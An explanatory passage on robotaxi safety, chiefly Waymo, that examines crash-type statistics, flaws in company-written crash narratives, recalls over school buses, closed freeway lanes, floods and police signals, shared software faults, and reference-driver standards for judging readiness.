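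A car can contribute to a crash without hitting anything, though. In October 2025, a routing error sent a Waymo that was not cleared for freeways onto US 101 near the Golden Gate Bridge. It stopped in the right-hand lane, about 30 metres past an entrance ramp. Four vehicles got around it safely, but the next one, an SUV, collided with a pickup truck, which crashed through a railing and fell more than 15 feet. Two people in the truck complained of back pain. No vehicle hit the Waymo, so a count of who hit whom would leave out its part. An attentive person who took a wrong turn onto a freeway would almost certainly have driven to the next exit.

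A collision record can also leave out a car's unusual behavior after the impact. The following month, a teenager in Arizona got out of a moving Waymo, which braked hard but ran over his foot at 4 mph. The car then stayed on his foot for more than eight minutes, until emergency workers lifted it off. Understanding AI suggests that Waymo may have made its cars less likely to move after a collision because of the Cruise dragging. If so, a change meant to prevent one machine-specific failure made this one worse.

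Robotaxis also spend much of their time stopping to let passengers in and out, which most cars rarely do. In the NHTSA analysis that Espeland presented, cars with no safety driver were in 242 sideswipes with a vehicle going the same way, and in 234 of them the other vehicle hit the robotaxi. The robotaxi was often stopped or picking up a passenger. In two of the accounts, a passenger opened a door into a passing car. Taxi passengers do that too, so the fairest comparison would be with taxis, but Waymo says there are no suitable public data on taxi or ride-hailing drivers.

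### What a different mix can't prove

Suppose human drivers in a city have 100 crashes, 20 while turning and 80 of other kinds. Automation cuts these to 2 and 32. Turning crashes were 20% of the total and are now 2 out of 34, or 5.9%. The mix has changed a great deal, yet the cars have no new kind of failure. They have simply removed 90% of one type and 60% of the rest. The general rule is:

change in a type's share = change in that type's rate / change in the overall rate

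In the example, the turning rate falls to 0.10 times its old value and the overall rate to 0.34 times. The turning share therefore falls to about 0.29 times its old value (0.10 / 0.34), which happens to be within Jang's range.

A crash type's growing share of the total can be equally misleading. In *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025), Kusano and colleagues sorted crashes over 56.7 million miles into eleven groups and found the largest reduction in collisions between vehicles at intersections. Waymo has since extended the count to 220.6 million miles, up to March 2026. The table gives Waymo's injury crashes and the number that human drivers would have had over the same distance. The shares are percentages of the nine groups shown.

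| Type of injury crash | Human drivers (expected) | Waymo | Change | Human share | Waymo share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicles at an intersection | 340 | 13 | 96% lower | 41% | 9% |
| Rear-end | 139 | 73 | 48% lower | 17% | 51% |
| Pedestrian | 81 | 6 | 93% lower | 10% | 4% |
| Single vehicle | 60 | 2 | 97% lower | 7% | 1% |
| Sideways contact between vehicles | 57 | 11 | 81% lower | 7% | 8% |
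| Cyclist | 56 | 9 | 84% lower | 7% | 6% |
| Following an earlier collision | 46 | 19 | 59% lower | 6% | 13% |
| Motorcycle | 38 | 6 | 84% lower | 5% | 4% |
| Other | 17 | 3 | 83% lower | 2% | 2% |

Waymo had about half as many rear-end crashes as human drivers would have had. Their share of all crashes still tripled, from 17% to 51%, because other types of crash fell further.

Waymo made the least progress on crashes it can do little to prevent, such as when it is waiting at a red light and a driver fails to stop behind it, or two other cars collide and slide into it. The same pattern appears in crashes that set off an airbag. Waymo had 8 head-on crashes of this kind where human drivers would have had 11, a difference that could be due to chance. It had no single-vehicle crashes of this kind, where human drivers would have had 45.

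This is fairly strong evidence that Waymo's cars have not inherited the human errors that cause most crashes. Drivers who speed, doze off or follow too closely tend to run off the road or into the car ahead, and Waymo's cars rarely do either. The pattern is weaker evidence against inherited habits such as rolling stops, because these seldom end in a crash.

Investigators can learn much less about machine-specific failures from the mix of crash types. In the invented city, turning would still make up 5.9% of crashes even if both of the remaining turning crashes happened because the software misjudged an oncoming car in a way that no attentive person would. To find such failures, investigators have to examine how the crashes of each type happened.

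When a person crashes alone, the car has often left the road. In Espeland's data, cars leaving the road accounted for only about 2% of 1,437 crashes involving light vehicles. Another 10% were frontal impacts involving no other moving vehicle. Where no safety driver was on board, 17% of those impacts were with debris, 12% with chains, cables or ropes, and 10% with automatic gate arms. Thin objects hanging across a car's path are plausibly hard for software to handle, because it has to determine whether a faint sensor return comes from something solid. People drive into chains and gate arms too, but they seldom tell the police, so there is no comparable count. NHTSA presented the figures as descriptive and made no claims about safety.

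### An earlier study of turning and twilight

An older and widely quoted study seems to contradict Jang on turning. Abdel-Aty and Ding (2024), in *A matched case-control analysis of autonomous vs human-driven vehicle accidents*, matched each of 548 Californian crashes involving automated vehicles with five human drivers' crashes at a similar place, day and time. In the automated vehicles' crashes, the odds that the vehicle had been turning were 1.99 times as high as in the human drivers' crashes, and the odds that the crash happened at dawn or dusk were 5.25 times as high.

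They described this as automated vehicles crashing more frequently in those conditions, but the study can't show that because it compared crashes only with other crashes, not with driving that ended safely. Its odds ratios therefore also describe the mix of crashes. Suppose human drivers have 10 crashes at dawn or dusk and 90 at other times, and automation cuts these to 7 and 12. The odds ratio is then (7/12) / (10/90) = 5.25, even though crashes at dawn and dusk have fallen by 30%.

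The size of the twilight effect is also uncertain, because the confidence interval for the 5.25 figure runs from 2.6 to 10.8. In the raw data, automated vehicles actually had a smaller share of their crashes at dawn or dusk than human drivers did (3.5% versus 4.9%), although the 3.5% includes cars with driver assistance. But Abdel-Aty and Ding again found higher odds at dawn or dusk when they ran a statistical model on the full, unmatched data, so the result doesn't depend on the matching. Low sun may well confuse cameras, but examiners would learn more by driving the same route at noon and at dusk than from crash data.

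The turning results differ partly because the two studies counted different events. Abdel-Aty and Ding counted any crash in which the automated vehicle was turning, including one in which it hesitated halfway through a right turn and the driver behind ran into it. Jang would class that as a rear-end crash, because Jang's turning category requires one vehicle, automated or not, to turn across the other's path. A cautious robotaxi could therefore have more turning crashes under Abdel-Aty and Ding's definition and fewer under Jang's. Abdel-Aty and Ding mention such caution as a possible cause of their result. Jang did not try to reconcile the two studies case by case.

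The studies also covered different drivers. Many of the older crashes happened while a test driver was steering. Abdel-Aty and Ding counted 67 cases in which an automated vehicle ran into the back of a human-driven one, and a person was driving it in 72% of them. In 252 cases a human-driven vehicle hit the automated one from behind, and the automation was on in 64% of those. These percentages allow a rough comparison between software and people in the same companies' vehicles:

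| Who was driving the automated vehicle | It hit the vehicle ahead | Another vehicle hit it from behind | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software | 19 | 161 | 0.12 |
| Test driver | 48 | 91 | 0.53 |

The ratio for software is almost the same as the one Jang found in driverless cars. The gap between the rows may exaggerate the software's advantage, since a software failure could count as a manual-control crash if the test driver grabbed the wheel just before the collision.

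Some newer work also relies on mixed data. Palit, Kumarasamy and Osman (2025), in *Data-Driven Analysis of Crash Patterns in SAE Level 2 and Level 4*, searched more than 2,500 federal crash records for patterns, but pooled robotaxis with driver-assistance cars. Tesla filed more of those records than any other company, so the patterns partly describe crashes of Teslas supervised by human drivers.

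### Accounts written by the companies

Most of these studies rely on short narratives that the companies write about their own cars. The wording can affect who appears to have hit whom. If a company writes that another driver braked suddenly and "contact occurred", a reader may think the other driver caused the collision, even though the robotaxi hit the other car from behind.

Jang compared the language model's reading of the crash narratives with the fixed fields that record where each vehicle made contact. The fields showed the automated car as the striking vehicle in 26 crashes. The model identified only 7 of these, although it was instructed to ignore fault and consider only the points of contact. Relying on the model would have lowered the share of crashes in which the automated car was the striking vehicle from 10.7% to 4.1%, so Jang used the fixed fields to calculate the ratio of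 0.121. The fields can also mislead, since damage to the front of a robotaxi may mean that somebody reversed into it.

The IIHS team also used narratives to decide which vehicle did what, but people read them, probably more accurately than the model did. Even if those readers had recognised only 7 in every 26 Waymos that struck another vehicle, as the model did, Waymo's cars would still have rear-ended others about 67% less often than human drivers did, rather than 91%.

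Some narratives also omit airbag deployments or injuries. Because of these omissions, the model classified 18% of the crashes with an airbag deployment and 7.5% of those with an injury as too minor to report to the police. The model's classification also changed in 14% of cases when Jang changed only the company's name in the narrative, which should not have mattered.

Reading every report by hand would avoid some of these errors, but Teoh and colleagues call that method unsustainable as the number of crashes grows. More fixed fields in the reports would help show who hit whom, but finding out why a crash happened would require video and the software's record of what it detected, which the federal reports don't include. Outsiders have even less information about crashes involving Tesla's robotaxis because the company redacts the entire narrative, according to Understanding AI.

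## Dangerous driving without a crash: school buses, closed freeways, floods and dead traffic lights

Federal crash data don't include cases where a robotaxi drives past a stopped school bus or through a construction site without hitting anything. In April 2026, Waymo's cars drove into closed construction zones on Phoenix freeways at least six times. When Waymo issued a recall in June, federal data listed four incidents involving its cars on or near the area's freeways, none in a construction zone, according to *Waymo merges back onto Phoenix freeways after software fix* (2026).

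Evidence of such behaviour comes instead from school bus cameras, passengers' videos, police citations and recall filings, in which a company must tell NHTSA what the defect is and how it was discovered. Waymo filed five relevant recalls between December 2025 and November 2026.

| Fault | Filed | Cars | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driving on past a stopped school bus | December 2025 | 3,067 | Software update |
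| Slowing but not stopping for a flooded road | May 2026 | 3,791 | Limits on where and when cars drive, with a final remedy to follow |
| Entering freeway construction zones | June 2026 | 3,871 | Software update and new operating procedures |
| Entering closed freeway lanes | November 2026 | 4,488 | No freeway driving, with a final remedy to follow |
| Moving off against a police officer's signal | November 2026 | 4,488 | Software update |

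Waymo's US rivals run far smaller fleets, so a shorter list of such cases from them would not show that their cars behave better.

### School buses

US drivers must generally stop for a school bus with flashing red lights and an extended stop arm, and stay stopped until it has finished loading. In October 2025 NHTSA opened an investigation into a Waymo that had not stayed stopped. According to NHTSA (2025), the car stopped, turned right to avoid the front corner of the bus, then turned left across its front and drove down its other side. On the way it passed close to students getting off.

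Waymo explained the cause in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). Its software has a feature that keeps the cars from holding up priority vehicles, such as public buses and school buses. On 20 August 2025 Waymo released a version with a new method of predicting other road users' intentions. Using those predictions, the software sometimes calculated that a car waiting for a school bus was holding up the bus or another priority vehicle, and moved the car out of the way.

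Passing a stopped school bus is a common offence among human drivers too, but they probably do it because they missed the lights, misunderstood the rule or lost patience. It is hard to imagine an attentive driver stopping for the stop arm and then deciding that the bus driver wanted her to move, so the cause in this case was specific to the machine.

Waymo deployed the release widely in mid-September, and its monitoring detected the first known case on 22 September, when a car slowed to 5 mph for a bus and then drove on. In October engineers investigated why such cases were increasing and found the fault. They updated every affected car between 5 and 17 November, finishing eight weeks after the first known case. At about 2 million miles a week, the fleet drove some 16 million miles in that time. Waymo knew of no collisions related to the fault, but it linked 12 citations to it.

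That fault probably doesn't explain every case. Atlanta's schools had reported six cases by December, and The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Waymo cars ignored stopped school buses in Atlanta. What happens now?* (2025) puts the start of that count in May, three months before the August release.

Austin's school district had documented 19 cases of Waymo cars passing stopped school buses. In one, according to NPR's *Waymo will recall software after its self-driving cars passed stopped school buses* (2025), the car drove past while a student who had just crossed in front of the bus was still in the road. The district asked Waymo to stop operating from 5:20 to 9:30 a.m. and from 3 to 7 p.m. Waymo refused because it believed its recent fixes were sufficient, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025). Its chief safety officer, Mauricio Peña,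 said in KSAT's *Waymo recalls certain models after reports of vehicles not stopping* (2025) that the updates had made the cars better than human drivers around school buses. He may have been right, but his statement did not include the rate at which either Waymo's cars or human drivers illegally pass stopped buses.

### A wrong answer from remote assistance

On the morning of 12 January 2026, about eight weeks after Waymo finished the update, one of its cars stopped for a school bus that was picking up students in Austin. The car was empty and was travelling in the opposite direction to the bus. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) gives this sequence:

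- The Waymo was the first vehicle to stop.
- Three other vehicles then passed the bus in the lane beside it.
- The Waymo sent a question to remote assistance: "is this a school bus with active signals?"
- Another vehicle passed the bus, this time on the Waymo's side of the road.
- A remote assistance worker in Novi, Michigan, answered "No".
- The Waymo drove past the bus, whose stop arms were still out, and the vehicle behind it followed.

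Six vehicles passed the bus in all, and none crashed. The Waymo had driven better than the traffic around it until a person gave it a wrong answer.

The NTSB is still investigating and has not said why the worker answered "No". One guess is that a still or jerky image caught the strobing red lights while they were dark. Waymo's design allowed a single wrong answer to send the car past the bus. It would make sense to demand more evidence before the car moves than before it waits, because a mistaken "No" could have led to a child's death, while a mistaken "Yes" would have delayed an empty car by a few seconds.

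Even a low error rate among remote staff can produce regular violations. Peña has said that Waymo's cars safely handle thousands of school buses a week, as Blad reported in *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities* (2026). Suppose the software asks for help with 200 buses a week that are loading, and staff wrongly answer "No" 1% of the time. The cars would then illegally pass two buses a week, even if the software followed every answer correctly. If Waymo required two workers to agree and their mistakes were independent, the rate would fall to about one a year. But both workers would see the same poor image, so the second check would probably help much less.

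An opinion piece in Streetsblog USA proposes that remote workers have defined powers, and that regulators know which actions these workers can authorise, how the company logs those actions, and how quickly it can withdraw the authority. In the Austin case, such a rule might let staff confirm that a bus is loading but prevent one worker alone from overruling a visible stop arm.

### Did the school-bus repair work?

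After the recall update, the software no longer put avoiding obstruction ahead of waiting for the bus. The update also made other improvements around school buses, but the violations continued. The Independent's *Waymo cars breaking law in Austin despite software update, new video shows* (2026) describes a video from 19 December 2025 in which a Waymo appears to slow without fully stopping as an adult and a child cross in front of it to reach a bus. By then, Austin's cameras had recorded at least 22 cases that school year, seven with children in view.

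The later cases may have had a different cause. Waymo told The Independent it had been collecting data with the district on various light patterns, and the car in the January case sent a query about whether the bus's signals were active. Both suggest that the software had trouble recognising the signals. If so, Waymo may have fixed the fault it described to NHTSA without stopping its cars from passing buses.

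In November 2026 NHTSA opened a recall query, an investigation into whether a recall fixed the problem. The query covers 2,895 cars, according to Reuters' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026). NHTSA said most of the incidents had happened after Waymo finished the update. Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March 2026.

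These statements are compatible. Waymo's cars drove with the fault for about eight weeks before the update was complete. The period since then is much longer, so most incidents could fall in it even if they became less frequent. If there were 20 incidents in the eight weeks before Waymo finished the update and 30 in the 17 weeks from then until mid-March, the rate would have fallen by roughly 30%, from 2.5 a week to about 1.8, which would be an improvement but not what most people would call a repair.

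The months since March are better evidence for Waymo. If its cars had still been passing even one bus a week in front of a camera, going this long without a citation would be very unlikely, even allowing for the summer holidays. This assumes that school districts and police have kept reporting the cars as they did before. NHTSA could settle the matter by asking Waymo how many stopped school buses its cars met each month and how many they passed. The same figures for human drivers, from the same bus cameras, would test Peña's claim.

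### Closed freeways

Waymo began taking passengers onto freeways in the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles and Phoenix in November 2025. Crews who work on a freeway often stand a few feet from fast traffic and rely on drivers to respect a row of cones. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), Waymo listed 13 occasions in spring 2026 when its cars failed to respect the cones.

On 11 April one Waymo car drove past signs closing a ramp and into a construction zone in Phoenix, and on 19 April five more did the same. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had improved how it found out about closures and responded to them. That was reasonable, since the road authority had planned the Phoenix closures in advance. But on 18 May seven cars in the Bay Area drove between cones into lanes where construction was under way. Waymo restricted freeway driving again the next day.

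According to the filing, the fault arose sometimes because the software failed to recognise the construction zone and sometimes because it gave too much weight to avoiding another hazard on the freeway. The first failure has a fairly close human counterpart, since an attentive person might miss a ramp sign at night. It is much harder to picture a sober driver steering between cones to avoid something else and then continuing at speed among the roadworks. Elliot Slade, a passenger in one of the cars that May, told CBS News in *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* (2026) that there were construction signs, lights and police in the distance, "and it sped up".

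In June Waymo recalled 3,871 cars for a software update. The update made the cars better at recognising construction zones, gave those zones more weight relative to other hazards, and made a car slow down when it detected that it might be in one. Waymo also expanded what remote assistance could do for a car that had entered a construction zone. It resumed some freeway driving on 25 June and finished updating the fleet by 29 June. Paying passengers returned to Phoenix freeways a month later, according to Engadget's *Waymos are starting to run on freeways again* (2026).

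Waymo's cars entered closed freeway lanes again in the autumn, eight times between 1 October and 6 November, according to a later recall filing described by the Vietnamese newspaper Tiền Phong. On 5 November three cars entered the same construction closure on US 101 near Burlingame, south of San Francisco. The next day another Waymo tried to pass police cars that were slowing traffic on Interstate 280. An officer swerved in front of it to slow it down, as Potter reported in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* (2026). That same day Waymo narrowed the conditions in which its cars could use freeways, but on 9 November three more cars drove into lanes that crews had coned off.

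California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred driverless Waymos from the state's freeways on 11 November. It called them "an imminent hazard to public safety" and noted that the latest cases came after Waymo's corrections in the spring. The ban will remain until Waymo shows it has fixed the problem. Waymo stopped commercial freeway rides in every other market the same day, though it is still testing on freeways with trained staff behind the wheel (Kelety, 2026, *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California*).

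Waymo replied that the encounters on US 101 involved no injuries or collisions, and it called them "largely isolated incidents". With so few cases, the lack of collisions doesn't show that the risk was small. If each of the 11 autumn incursions had a one-in-ten chance of ending in a collision, there would still be about a 31% chance of no collisions at all. The word "isolated" is harder to accept, because at least 18 of the 24 incursions in the two filings happened on just four days.

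It is less clear how much the June repair achieved. Waymo listed 13 incursions between 11 April and 18 May and 11 between 1 October and 9 November, both periods of just under six weeks. But Waymo had added freeway service in Austin by the autumn, and its cars may have driven many more freeway miles, so the rate of incursions could have fallen considerably. People outside the company cannot tell unless Waymo publishes its freeway mileage or, better still, the number of closures its cars passed correctly.

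Waymo filed a recall covering closed freeway lanes on 19 November and was still working on the remedy, according to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* (2026). In WPXI's *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on US freeways* (2026), Billy Riggs of the University of San Francisco said the data show that automated vehicles are safer than human drivers, but that they can identify everything on the road and often still "can't understand context". His explanation fits the police cars on Interstate 280 better than the cones near Burlingame, because a car needs very little context to recognise that a lane blocked by cones is closed.

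### An officer's signal that the software dropped

Waymo filed another recall on the same day, this one after a crash. On 8 May 2026 a Waymo reached a junction where police were directing traffic by hand. The software recognised an officer's signal to stop, and the car stopped. Crossing traffic then blocked its view of the officer. Once the junction looked clear, the car moved off without any signal to go and collided with a vehicle that came out from behind a large obstruction. AutoSpies' *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet* (2026) and Tiền Phong both give this account from the filing.

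Waymo concluded that the software did not reliably keep following an instruction when the person who gave it was out of sight. The Uber car in Tempe and the Cruise car in San Francisco had also lost information about a person they had already detected. People forget things too, but an attentive driver who has just stopped for a police officer doesn't assume the order has ended because a lorry blocks the view. Similar failures in three companies' cars are better evidence of a machine-specific weakness than any one of the crashes.

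Waymo began sending out a fix in mid-September and finished on 6 November, six months after the crash. It knows of no other crash with this cause, so it will take a long time to learn from road data whether the fix worked. An examiner could check in an afternoon on a test track by signalling the car to stop, having a van block the car's view of her, and seeing whether the car waited. She could then vary how long the van stayed there.

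### One fault in many cars

Every car that runs the same release of Waymo's software has the same weaknesses, whereas human drivers learned to drive separately and have different ones. Engineers call this kind of defect a shared fault, and it changes the pattern of failures even if the average number stays the same.

Suppose three vehicles approach a closed lane, and each has a 1% chance of entering it. If humans drive them and make their decisions independently, the chance that all three enter is 0.01 × 0.01 × 0.01, or one in a million. If the vehicles are driverless and the whole 1% comes from a fault they all share, all three enter whenever one does, so the chance is one in a hundred.

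| | Three independent drivers | Three cars with one shared fault |
|---|---|---|
| Average number that enter | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| Chance that at least one enters | About 3% | 1% |
| Chance that all three enter | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 in 100 |

A crash rate depends only on the average, so the two groups would look equally safe by that measure. A road crew might disagree, because the shared fault causes trouble on fewer nights but sends three cars through the cones each time.

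Real driverless cars fall somewhere between the two columns, because each approaches the closure at its own speed and angle and in different traffic. But even if only half of each car's 1% chance of entering comes from a shared fault and the rest from independent causes, all three enter about once in 200 times, which is 5,000 times as often as three independent drivers would.

The clusters in Waymo's filings fit a shared fault but don't prove one, because human errors can cluster too. The drivers of five other vehicles passed the Austin school bus within a short time, perhaps because they misunderstood the same rule or followed each other's example. If a crew sets out cones badly, many drivers may enter the closed lane. If almost no human drivers entered the same closures on the same days, the software was probably the cause, but Waymo's filings contain no such count.

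Shared software also makes errors far easier to fix. Waymo sent its June update to 3,871 cars in two weeks. Nobody could change that many human drivers' habits so quickly, and most drivers would learn nothing from a stranger's mistake in another city. One car's failure can lead to a correction in every car, including those that have never encountered a school bus or a closed lane. This is one of the best arguments for driverless cars, but it depends on the company noticing the failure, finding the right cause and fixing it without introducing another.

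The school-bus fault arrived in such an update. A company can limit the damage by giving new software to a few cars first, but a small trial can easily miss a rare fault. Waymo linked 12 citations to the fault over about seven weeks, or roughly one for every 1.2 million miles. If it had first tried the release on 5% of its fleet for four weeks, those cars would have driven about 400,000 miles, with less than a one-in-three chance of receiving any citations.

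Other faults don't come from an update. Waymo said the flood and freeway recalls affected systems dating back to March 2022. Engineers can find a fault like the school-bus one by running the old and new software through the same scenes and looking for differences, but this would not reveal a weakness that every version shares.

### Flooded roads

On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo in San Antonio, Texas, came to a flooded road with a 40 mph limit. Its software detected water that might be too deep to cross, but the car only slowed down and drove on. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), Waymo said its cars could do this on higher-speed roads.

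This case looks the most like human driving. People also see water across a road, slow down and decide to drive through it, usually because they misjudge the depth. Waymo didn't explain in its filing why the car kept going after detecting the water. The software may have underestimated the danger, as people do, or it may have had a rule against stopping on a fast road, which would be a different error.

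Waymo restricted the operating domain the same day, changing its maps and using weather information to keep cars away from faster roads when and where flooding was likely. This kind of repair is quick and doesn't require the software to learn anything, but the company has to predict where the water will be. By 22 May Waymo had paused its Atlanta service after a car stopped in flood water there, as the Los Angeles Times' *Waymo suspends all freeway rides over safety* (2026) reported. The restriction had not been enough. Pausing the service protects people while the pause lasts, but it leaves them with a service that stops in bad weather.

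### Power cuts and emergency scenes

A car that stops when it should keep moving can also be dangerous. CBS News reports that some Waymo robotaxis shut down during a San Francisco power cut in December 2025. California requires human drivers to treat a dead traffic light as an all-way stop. People do this clumsily, but they rarely abandon their cars in the road.

Events like this are particularly hard on a service that relies on remote assistance, because every car may need help at once. If each car in a fleet of 1,000 asks one question an hour and a worker takes 30 seconds to answer, about eight workers are busy on average. If the traffic lights go out and each car asks a question every five minutes, the fleet needs 100 workers. With fewer, questions queue up and cars wait in junctions for answers. A test of one car at one dead light would miss this problem, but a company could test for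 it by simulating a blackout across the whole city.

Stationary cars are a particular problem for emergency crews. In July 2026 NHTSA's administrator, Jonathan Morrison, wrote to developers of automated vehicles about a "clear pattern" of cars driving into emergency scenes, blocking ambulances and fire engines, and failing to respond properly to flashing lights, cones, smoke and fire. His letter, which named no companies, said these were not rare "edge cases" and asked for proposed solutions by the end of the month, according to dpa-AFX's *U.S. Auto Safety Agency Orders Autonomous Vehicle Developers To Address Emergency Response* (2026).

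Machine Herald (2026), a site with articles written by a language model, describes one example, which it credits to TechCrunch. In August 2025 a grass fire blocked Interstate 280 near Redwood City, California, and police told drivers to reverse along the freeway. A Waymo couldn't do it. The remote assistance worker had to call 911, and an officer spent about half an hour moving the car to a car park. Designers have good reason to prevent a car from reversing on a freeway, which is normally illegal and very dangerous, but a person would have understood that the police instruction overrode the usual rule.

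Human drivers also get in the way of ambulances, and nobody has published a comparison of how often they and robotaxis do so. The harm would also be difficult to count. If a patient dies because a robotaxi held up an ambulance for two minutes, the death doesn't affect the operator's crash rate, since the car hit nobody.

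## Can comparison with a careful human driver show readiness?

Crash rates and recalls show how driverless cars behave after release. To judge a car before release, a company or regulator can put it and a careful human driver in the same situation, usually in simulation, and compare what they do. Similarly, investigators can ask after a collision whether a careful driver would have avoided it. The answer depends heavily on what they assume about that driver, including how fast the driver was already going.

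### The legal standard

In June 2026 the UN's forum on vehicle regulations adopted common rules requiring automated driving systems (ADS) to match or exceed a competent human driver (UN News, 2026). The January draft was worded more fully, requiring that an ADS create no unreasonable risks and drive at least as well as a "competent and careful human driver", according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA Adopts Draft Global Regulation on Automated Driving Systems* (2026). The rules also give manufacturers other duties, such as recording safety data.

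Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 sets almost the same standard. It requires the government to write safety principles aimed at making automated cars at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers". British courts are familiar with this standard, because the law defines careless driving as driving that falls below what would be expected of a competent and careful driver.

A careful human driver is a stricter standard than the average driver. But it is a general concept with no set response time or braking distance, so somebody has to turn it into a test.

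The UN has left most of that work to manufacturers. The forum is part of the UN Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE), whose *ADS guidance and interpretation document* (2026) includes a British proposal that each manufacturer explain how it determines and applies the standard. Under UNECE's revised wording, a manufacturer can use a reference driver (a model or description of a careful, attentive human), rely on required behaviours such as slowing down near children, or combine several methods. UNECE does not presume that any approach is better than another, and it asks manufacturers to allow for national differences. The guidance was still a draft in spring 2026, with further work planned for September, according to UNECE's *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document on Global Technical Regulation* (2026).

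The flexibility is reasonable, since a motorway lorry and a city robotaxi need different tests. It also means two companies could meet the same legal standard by comparing their cars with quite different drivers.

### How a reference driver works

Engineers usually run a reference driver through a simulated emergency in four steps:

1. They fix the moment at which the hazard becomes apparent.
2. They add a response time, during which the car carries on as before.
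3. They apply the brakes, and in some models the steering.
4. They calculate whether the car hits anything and, if so, how fast.

They then run the ADS through the same emergency and compare the results.

UN Regulation 157, which covers systems that keep a car in its lane on motorways, has used this method since 2021. It separates preventable collisions from unpreventable ones "based on the simulated performance of a skilled and attentive human driver", in words that *Scenario-based assessment of automated driving systems* (2024) quotes. An ADS must avoid the preventable ones. When another vehicle cuts in, the regulation's main reference driver has these parameters:

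| Step | Value |
|---|---|
| Hazard becomes apparent | The other vehicle is more than 0.375 m from the centre of its lane |
| Time to judge the risk | 0.4 seconds |
| Further delay before braking starts | 0.75 seconds |
| Time for braking to build up | 0.6 seconds |
| Full braking | 0.774 g, or about 7.6 m/s² |

Suppose an automated car is travelling at 25 metres per second (90 km/h) when a car travelling at 15 metres per second starts to move into its lane. The gap closes at 10 metres per second. The reference driver uses up 11.5 metres of the gap before braking, another 5.5 metres while the braking builds up, and 3.9 metres at full braking before the two speeds match. It therefore avoids a collision if the gap was at least 21 metres when the hazard became apparent. The automated car fails the test if it crashes from a gap of 23 metres, but not if it crashes from 15 metres, because the reference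 driver would have crashed too.

Each extra tenth of a second of response time adds a metre to that boundary. If a manufacturer chose a reference driver that responded 0.4 seconds later, the boundary would be 25 metres, and the crash from 23 metres would count as unpreventable.

Regulation 157 offers a second reference driver, the fuzzy safety model, which *The Application of Driver Models in the Safety Assessment of Autonomous Vehicles* (2023) describes alongside the first. It rates danger on a sliding scale and can brake gently before a situation becomes urgent. The two models can produce different results on whether a collision was preventable. *Scenario-based assessment of automated driving systems* found that the results also depend on the test criteria and the numbers engineers use to describe a scenario.

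### Waymo's attentive driver

People don't have a fixed response time, and they generally respond faster when a situation is more urgent. *Modeling Road User Response Timing in Naturalistic Traffic Conflicts* (Engström, Liu and colleagues, 2022) cites an analysis of many experiments in which the vehicle ahead braked. The average response time ranged from 0.5 to 1.5 seconds between experiments, and the time gap between the two vehicles explained 88% of the variation.

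It can also be hard to say when the clock should start. Suppose a driver on a main road sees a car approaching from a side road, where it should give way. She may watch it for several seconds without braking, because she expects it to stop. It would make little sense to count those seconds as a slow response. Engström and colleagues, who developed the model for Waymo, start the clock when the other car does something that conflicts with her expectation:

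response time = *a* + *b* × ramp-up time

The ramp-up time runs from the first surprising sign until the conflict is clear. A child who dashes out from behind a van produces a short ramp-up and a fast response, while a car that creeps out of a side road produces a longer ramp-up and a slower response. Waymo fitted the line to recordings of real crashes and near-crashes in which the drivers were watching the road. A smaller *a* makes the reference driver respond faster in every situation, as if it represented a faster group of people. Waymo uses a smaller value in tests with pedestrians and cyclists than with other vehicles.

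Any general response time is hard to apply to head-on conflicts. *Benchmarking Driver Responses in Head-On Conflicts* (2026) describes drivers who notice the hazard but wait before responding. How long they wait depends partly on how much time is left and how uncertain they are about what will happen. A driver may reasonably hope that the oncoming car will move back into its own lane.

Waymo calls its reference driver NIEON, short for "non-impaired, eyes on the conflict". *Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System* (Kusano, Beatty and colleagues, 2022) describes how the company used it before starting driverless service in San Francisco and central Phoenix. The researchers ran the automated driving system through more than 13,000 simulated scenarios in which another road user did something surprising. Of these, 48% involved pedestrians or cyclists.

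The Waymo team sorted the scenarios into 35 groups by type of conflict. To pass, the ADS had to do at least as well as NIEON in each group, both in the number of collisions and in the number of serious-injury events. A collision with a child counted as a serious-injury event if the estimated chance of serious injury was at least 1.5%, while the threshold for other pedestrians was 10%. The ADS passed. For each new driverless launch, engineers also repeat about 70 scenarios on a test track, using mannequins, to check that the simulator doesn't underestimate collisions.

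NIEON is in some ways better than any human driver could be. It never looks away from the road, and the software tries braking, swerving left and swerving right, then keeps whichever turns out best. A person has to choose without knowing the outcome. In *Collision Avoidance Effectiveness of an Automated Driving System*, Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues (2026) report that in simulations of 16 conflicts based on fatal crashes, Waymo's system removed 93% of the serious-injury risk and NIEON removed 84%, so less than half as much risk remained with Waymo's system.

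However, Waymo designed NIEON, set its response time and selected the 13,000 scenarios. Publishing the method lets outsiders criticise those choices, but they would need the scenarios and the results for each one to check whether the ADS should have passed.

### The Santa Monica collision

On 23 January 2026 a Waymo with nobody inside hit a nine-year-old girl near an elementary school in Santa Monica, California. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026) gives a preliminary account based on video from the car and the school. At about 8:30 a.m. the car had dropped off a passenger in front of the school, turned left and headed north at 17 mph. Five vehicles were queuing at a stop sign in the opposite lane. The girl got out of the last one and crossed quickly between it and a large SUV ahead. The Waymo braked but hit her near its right headlight.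 She fell, then walked to the kerb with minor injuries.

Police said the child had crossed outside the crosswalk and away from the crossing guard, according to Axios' *Feds investigating after Waymo robotaxi hits a child near a school* (2026).

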